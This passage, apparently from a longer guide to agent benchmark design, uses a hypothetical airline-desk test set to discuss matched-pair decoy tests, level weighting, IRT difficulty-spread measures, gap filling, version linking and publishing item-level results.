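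One failed run can belong to several categories. Two experts who labelled the same 40 transcripts reached a κ (kappa) of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled 40 transcripts, and its labels reached a κ of 0.84 with those of one human annotator. This is oddly higher than the agreement between the two experts. The model's labels may reflect that annotator's reading of the categories, which another expert might not share.

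Wang and colleagues used the model to label failures on a large scale, and concluded that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks grow longer. But their main chart sorts failures by domain, so it doesn't show how the mix changes with length. That change matters for a levelled set because if the complex airline items have more failures than the intermediate ones but the same mix of causes, the decoy and the forbidden flight are probably not responsible for the extra failures.

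The airline desk's makers also need narrower categories than these, matched to the claims in their labels: the agent cancelled the wrong trip, booked the forbidden flight, made the changes in the wrong order, or failed in some other way. They can categorize most failures by checking the final database, without a judge. For the rest, two reviewers should label the transcripts without knowing the item's level, because reviewers who expect a decoy to cause a failure will tend to conclude that it did.

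### A matched-pair test for the decoy booking

The two items in a matched pair differ in only one respect. *AgentAbstain* (2026) consists entirely of such pairs, and in each pair a single change means the agent should act in one item and refrain in the other. The base and hardened items from Keren and colleagues are also pairs, but hardening changes several things at once. The drop in success therefore shows that the traps as a group make items harder, but not whether the decoys contribute.

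To test decoy bookings such as Jonas Lindt's Chicago trip, the airline desk's makers run every complex item in three versions:

| Version | Extra booking on the account | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Jonas Lindt, Denver to Chicago, 3 July, $100 | The item as it stands |
| Harmless | Jonas Lindt, Denver to Seattle, 3 July, $100 | Same amount of data, but no resemblance to the trip she wants to cancel |
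| None | No extra booking | Shows whether an additional record matters at all |

The request, the forbidden flight, the policy and the reference solution stay the same. Only the destination differs between the decoy and harmless versions, so a difference in success can't come from the length of the records. Testing eight agents five times on each of the two additional versions of 40 items takes 3,200 runs, which cost about $256 at Gemini 3 Flash's price.

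Before the trial, the makers should write down how they will interpret each result:

| Result | Verdict on the decoy |
|---|---|
| Agents pass more often in the harmless version, and the additional failures in the decoy version end with Jonas Lindt's trip cancelled | Confirmed |
| Decoy and harmless versions are equally hard, and both are harder than the version without an extra booking | Refuted: any additional record has this effect |
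| All three versions are equally hard | Refuted: the decoy adds nothing |
| Agents pass less often in the decoy version, but leave Jonas Lindt's trip alone | Undecided until someone reads the transcripts |
| Agents pass more often in the decoy version | Refuted: the second Chicago trip may prompt them to check more carefully |

Suppose the agent that passed 27 intermediate items and 18 complex ones passes 25 in the harmless version and 26 with no extra booking. It passes 17 items in both the decoy and harmless versions, eight only in the harmless version and one only in the decoy version, and it fails 14 in both. If the resemblance made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the resemblance matters, though weaker than it looks because the 40 items come from only ten tool sequences. If the agent cancelled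 Jonas Lindt's trip in seven of the eight items it passed only in the harmless version, the decoy is working as intended.

The same results cast doubt on the other half of the label, the rule about partner airlines. When the decoy is removed but the forbidden flight stays, the agent passes 26 items, only one fewer than at the intermediate level, so the rule adds almost no difficulty for this agent. The makers can check this with another pair of versions, one in which the partner's flight leaves after the $45 flight and one in which it leaves before. In the second, an agent looking for the latest flight has no reason to choose the partner's. If the rest of the panel also passes both versions equally often, the level tests decoys, and its description should no longer claim that it tests the rule.

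The 14 items that the agent fails in both versions could hide some of the decoy's effect, because an agent that chooses the wrong return flight fails whichever trip it cancels. So the makers should also count how often the agent cancels Jonas Lindt's trip across all 40 items.

Test designers also have to check that the agent saw the decoy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a trial of a search tool in which the agent worked for 41 turns on one task without calling the tool, so that task provided no evidence about the tool. In the airline example, a story might include Mara Lindt's reservation number. The agent could then cancel the right trip without ever seeing the other one, and the pair would count as evidence that the decoy is harmless.

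### Items that no agent solves

Matched pairs are especially useful for the hardest items, where success rates alone can't show why agents failed. Keren and colleagues manually reviewed the 15 items that every agent failed (one for the airline, seven for the shop and seven for the telephone company). They found no broken items and attributed the failures to mistakes by the agents.

But "mistakes by the agents" is too broad a category to support a difficulty label. An agent may have chosen a decoy, believed a customer who misremembered a date, or lost track during a solution that takes a dozen calls. In TASTE, a hardened item has a base version with the same reference solution, which makes the cause easier to find. If agents pass the base version, the traps caused the failures, and the makers can add the traps back one at a time to see which one was responsible. If agents fail the base version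 too, the traps aren't needed to explain the failures, and the makers can look for the cause in the sequence of calls.

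## Choosing the number of items at each level, filling gaps and updating the set

The airline-desk set has 40 items at each level, but a different split could change which agent scores higher. Take the two agents that tied at 81 of 120, one with 36, 27 and 18 passes at the three levels and the other with 27 at each. If their success rates at each level stayed the same, other mixes would give these totals:

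| Basic, intermediate and complex items | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 82.1% | 67.5% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 58.5% | 67.5% |

The first agent leads whenever the set has more basic items than complex ones, and the second leads whenever it has fewer.

Changing the share of items at each level can also reverse the ranking of real agents. On Agentick's puzzles, GPT-5 mini averages 0.310 over the four levels and PPO, the collection of small trained networks, averages 0.287. PPO scores higher only at the easy level, so it would lead overall if easy puzzles made up more than about 38% of the set and the other three levels shared the rest equally.

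### Weights and item counts

Makers should therefore publish a score for each level. If they also want a total score, they must choose and state the weights. An airline might know that 70% of its requests are basic, 25% intermediate and 5% complex. With those weights, the total estimates the share of requests the agent would handle correctly.

The number of items doesn't have to follow the weights. Copying the airline's mix in a set of 120 would leave only six complex items. For the first agent, and treating the items as independent, the two designs compare as follows:

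| Items per level | Standard error, complex level | Standard error, weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| 84, 30, 6 | 20 points | 3.3 points |
| 40, 40, 40 | 8 points | 3.8 points |

Using equal numbers of items at each level makes the total score less precise by half a point, but it makes the score on complex items far more precise. Even so, 40 items give only a rough estimate. If an agent passes 18 of 40, the 95% interval for its pass rate is about 31% to 60%, and halving the width of that interval would take about 160 items.

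Weights can also change by accident. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, warns that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. If the airline desk's makers split the complex level in two and averaged the four level scores, complex items would count for half of the total instead of a third.

Even with a fixed mix of levels, a lead of less than one percentage point is weak evidence that one model is better, because the order of close models can depend on which items are chosen. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied five benchmarks of written questions. From each they selected the half of the items that least favoured any model family, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. The overall rankings hardly changed. But among pairs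 of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% for random halves with the same mix. On the fifth, the selected and random halves gave about the same rate.

### Two measures of how difficulty is spread

Two test sets with 40 items per level can still differ in how hard those items are. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a benchmark as a distribution of items along a difficulty scale. They estimate difficulties with the one-parameter IRT model and rescale them so the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1.

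Their first measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to match a target distribution. If the target is an even spread, the distance is

W = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ − uᵢ|, with uᵢ = (i − ½)/n

where n is the number of items, zᵢ the difficulty of the i-th easiest item, and uᵢ the place that item would have in an even spread. The second measure is the largest gap between neighbouring items:

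G = max (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ)

Five invented airline items show the calculation:

| Item | IRT difficulty | Rescaled (z) | Even spread (u) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −2.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Basic | −1.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Intermediate | −1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Intermediate | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Complex | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The distances add up to 1.0, so W is 0.20. The largest gap runs from 0.4 to 1.0, so G is 0.6. A sixth item at 0.7, in the middle of the gap, would reduce W to 0.13 and G to 0.3.

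Because rescaling always puts the hardest item at 1, neither measure can show that the set has become too easy for agents. One extreme item also distorts both measures. If the makers added an item with an IRT difficulty of 6, rescaling would shrink the gap of 0.6 to 0.3, even with no new item inside it. A broken item that no agent can pass could have this effect, so makers should calculate the measures only after the audit.

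### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and colleagues prove three results. The first concerns comparisons between two agents. Let D be the difference between their expected scores on the set, and D* the difference they would have on items that follow the target distribution. Then

|D − D*| ≤ L × W

where L is the fastest rate at which the difference between the agents changes along the difficulty scale. With W = 0.20 and L = 0.4, the set misstates the difference by at most 8 points. If the agents differ by more than 8 points on the target distribution, the set ranks them the same way, apart from chance. Makers rarely know L, because they would need the agents' success rates at every difficulty, so the formula is more useful as a reason to keep W small than as a way to calculate an error.

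The theorem is also in tension with the model used to estimate the items' difficulties. Under that one-parameter model, changing the mix of items could shrink an agent's lead but never reverse it, so two agents can swap ranks, as PPO and GPT-5 mini did, only where the model doesn't hold. Sun and colleagues tried models with several abilities per agent, but most of the estimates were unstable. An item's difficulty is therefore best understood as an average over the agents on the panel.

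The second theorem is about choosing a target. Suppose the makers know that one agent is better by 10 points on average over the whole scale, but don't know at which difficulties. If they spread the items evenly, the expected difference in scores is 10 points wherever the advantage lies. With any other spread, the scores would understate the advantage if it lay where the set has few items.

An even spread is a sensible default for a general-purpose set whose future users are unknown, but a poor choice for an airline that knows its own mix of requests. It also wastes items if the aim is to rank the strongest agents, since the most informative items are the ones those agents pass about half the time. Whether a spread is even also depends on the scale, because items with evenly spread IRT difficulties won't have evenly spread human times or failure rates.

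The third theorem shows that if an agent improves only within a range of difficulty that fits inside a gap, no number of runs will reveal the improvement. If the range is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one item, and enough runs will reveal the improvement. The theorem assumes that success depends on difficulty alone, but an airline agent that learns to check passengers' names will improve on items with a decoy booking, whatever their difficulty. The makers would see that progress in results broken down by feature, even if the scale had a large gap.

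### The survey of 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues calculated both measures for 25 benchmarks. Ten had a distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread, with the highest value (0.178) for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Eight had a gap of at least 0.10. Four of the 25 test agents:

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
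| GAIA | 165 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0.469 |
| USACO (competition programming) | 307 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.354 |

All four are fairly close to an even spread. The gaps are harder to interpret, because small sets have gaps by chance. If items had random difficulties, the largest gap would average about 0.10 in a set of 45 and 0.09 in a set of 50. The largest gap in CORE-Bench Hard is barely above that. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, has a gap of 0.165, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance.

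The figures for agents also come from less data. For most benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 models 4 to 32 times on each item. For the agent benchmarks, they used one run per item from each of 15 to 66 models on a public leaderboard. If every agent attempts every item, items with the same number of passes get the same difficulty. Fifteen agents with one run each allow only 16 difficulty values, so some gap must be at least 1/15, or 0.067, even in a set of 307 items. If USACO's estimates came from about 15 agents, its gap of 0.082 could be due mostly to the small number of agents. Eight agents with five runs each allow 41 values, which is enough for the airline desk.

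### Filling a gap with BenchFill

Makers can even out a set by removing items from crowded parts of the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues did this with eight mathematics benchmarks and compared each one's ranking of models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random gave 0.895. The airline desk test set has too few items to remove any, so its makers would have to add some.

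BenchFill, a procedure from the same paper, adds items by rewriting existing ones:

1. It sets the middle of a gap as the target difficulty.
2. It picks the four items closest to the target, and a language model writes four variants of each. The model also gets up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties as examples.
3. GPT-5.4 checks the reference answers and discards variants with wrong ones.
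4. The panel of models attempts each remaining variant. The software estimates its difficulty while holding the models' abilities fixed, which puts the variant on the existing scale.
5. The variants join the pool of examples for the next round. The search ends when one is within 0.01 of the target, or after eight rounds, and at least three people check the closest variant.

Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the sum of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 32.7%, close to the 35.1% that perfect placement would give. With the same number of rewrites but no feedback from earlier rounds, the reduction was 17.5%. All 24 added items passed human review.

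The chosen items' estimated difficulties were within 0.005 of the target on average. The true gap is probably larger, because BenchFill picks the variant with the closest estimate from up to 128, and those estimates contain some chance error. Fresh runs would place some of the items further from the target.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether adding one item helps to detect progress. They trained three models so that each improved at difficulties inside a gap, and tested each model before and after on a set of 30 competition problems. The gains were too small to detect on the original problems, but were detectable for all three models once BenchFill had added one item. For one model, the published average gain was 0.21 points over 30 problems and 3.43 points over 31, so accuracy on the added problem must have gone from 0% to 100%. For the other two models, accuracy on that problem rose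 by about 72 and 84 points. A jump on one problem can't show whether a model improved over a range of difficulty or only on problems like that one.

In one round at the airline desk, eight agents would each attempt 16 variants five times, which makes 640 runs and would cost $51 at Gemini 3 Flash's price. Eight rounds to fill one gap would cost about $410. Rewriting towards a target difficulty has the same risk as tuning towards a target success rate, since a variant may reach the target for an unintended reason.

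The makers could fill a gap between the intermediate and complex levels with less work by reusing versions of the complex items from the matched-pair test that have a forbidden flight but no decoy booking. These may well fall between the two levels in difficulty. They would need their own label because they contain only one of the two features that define the complex level.

### When to retire or replace a level

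The airline desk's makers could decide in advance when a level counts as saturated, for example when three agents from different developers pass at least 38 of 40 complex items, and prepare a harder level at that point. Waiting until every agent passes every item would be a mistake, because METR found that its time horizons became more sensitive to analysis choices as its tasks saturated. For example, correcting one modelling error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier models.

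The makers should add the harder level above the complex one, perhaps with four linked changes, and leave the existing definitions alone. If "complex" meant three changes in one version and four in the next, the two versions' scores on that level would not be comparable. The new level needs the same checks and trials as the others.

A basic level that agents now pass easily is still worth running, since an airline needs to know that a new agent hasn't become worse at simple requests. The level also shouldn't be made smaller, because passing all of 40 items is good evidence of a success rate above about 93%, while passing all of ten is good evidence only of a rate above about 74%.

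*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, uses estimated difficulties to retire single items that have become too easy. That suits a set without fixed levels, but in the airline-desk set, removing the complex items that agents pass would in effect sort items by agents' results. The makers should instead replace a whole tool sequence, with all its stories, when it has leaked or proved faulty.

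Sometimes a whole test set has to be retired, as when OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and published its reasons. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page keeps the old results but labels the benchmark "Flawed". This is better than deleting the results, because people can still interpret earlier claims.

### Linking a new version to the old one

Scores from two versions of the test set aren't directly comparable. Suppose an old agent passes 45% of the complex items in version 1 and only 35% of those in version 2, while a new agent passes 50% of those in version 2. The new agent is 15 points better on the same items, but comparing its score with the old agent's version 1 score would show a difference of only 5 points.

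METR's move to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 had a similar effect. METR estimated that time horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the old version and every 131 days on the new one. The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the seven models with results on both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so multiplying all the old horizons by the same number wouldn't convert them to new ones. Seven models give only a rough conversion, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 models to detect a 10% departure from a single multiplier.

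The most direct way to link versions is to run old agents on the new items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this works well with models but is rarely feasible with people, who can't answer every item. The makers must still be able to run the old agents, so their panel should include some models whose weights they can download and store.

Anchor items, which stay the same in both versions, can reduce the need for reruns. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) holds the anchors' estimated difficulties fixed and places new items on the same scale. With 100 anchors per dataset, this method predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 points. Anchors that covered the whole range of difficulty worked better than those that separated the models most sharply. But the method needs results from dozens of models, and on one of the two collections tested it became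 reliable only with about 100 models. The airline desk has only eight agents, and 100 anchors would be most of its 120 items, so it is simpler to rerun the whole panel on every item for $384.

A small panel of models can still give a stable order of difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) calibrated written test items on nine models, then repeated the calibration with each model left out in turn. The order of the items hardly changed (rank correlations of at least 0.978). The typical item moved by about 0.1 on the IRT scale, but the 95th percentile of these shifts was between 0.34 and 0.52, depending on the kind of test.

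An old panel is much less useful for items that are far too hard for it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a new model had an ability of about 3.6, while the best panel model had 1.05. That panel model would pass only about 7% of the items that the new model passes half the time. In five runs on one such item, it would usually fail every time, which shows only that the item is hard. The airline desk's makers need to add stronger agents to the panel before they calibrate a new top level.

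Even with full reruns, a few private anchors at each level are a useful check for leaks. If new agents' gains over old agents are much larger on the anchors than on the new items, the anchors have probably leaked. The makers should also drop anchors with unreliable estimates. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method for the Duolingo English Test that removes any anchor whose estimates haven't settled in either of the two periods it links.

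How much to rerun depends on what changed:

| Change | What the makers should do |
|---|---|
| Corrected grader | Regrade the stored results, without new runs |
| Corrected request or database | Rerun every agent on that item |
| New items at an existing level | Run old agents of varied ability on the new items |
| New customer model, policy, tools or harness | Rerun every agent on the whole set |

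If the makers can no longer run an old agent, its score should stay listed under the version of the test set it was run on. METR keeps the results for both versions of its tasks on one page under separate version numbers, with the code and data. Epoch AI gives the date of a major change to its harness and says it uses 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

### What to publish

With each version, the airline desk's makers should publish:

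| Information | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Generator settings, and the models that wrote the items, verified them and played the customer | Whether a model family may have an advantage |
| Rejected items, with the reason for each | Whether the checks removed hard items |
| Acceptance rate at each level | Whether one level was harder to produce than the others |
| Audit sample and faults found, by level | How much of a drop in scores could come from errors |
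| Scores by level with intervals, and the weights in any total | Whether a difference between agents could be chance |
| Every agent's result on every run of every item | All of the above calculations |

Suppose the makers had to generate 46 basic, 53 intermediate and 80 complex items to get 40 accepted items at each level. The acceptance rates are 87%, 75% and 50%. The reasons for rejection help explain the low rate for complex items. If most of the 40 rejected complex items had missing records, the problem was in the generator. If most were rejected only because the verifier agent didn't solve them, the check has probably removed some of the hardest items from that level.

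Results for each item matter because averages can hide which items an agent attempted. *GIM* gives the example of models that can't process images and skip the items with images, so their averages cover fewer items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that item-level results let others check whether individual items work as intended. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format and a public collection for these results. In one demonstration, an IRT analysis of three of its datasets suggested that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, may soon be saturated, while a set of word puzzles should stay hard for longer.

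To avoid leaking the current items, the makers can at first publish only the results, labelled by item number, and a few sample items. They can release the full text and the random seed when they retire the version.

Outside readers can then look for odd patterns without seeing the items. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking for agents that consistently fail easy tasks and for agents that succeed only on difficult ones, because the easy tasks may be impossible and the difficult ones may contain shortcuts. The airline desk's item numbers should show which items belong to the same family. If several agents fail a basic item but pass the intermediate and complex items built from it, the makers should inspect all three.
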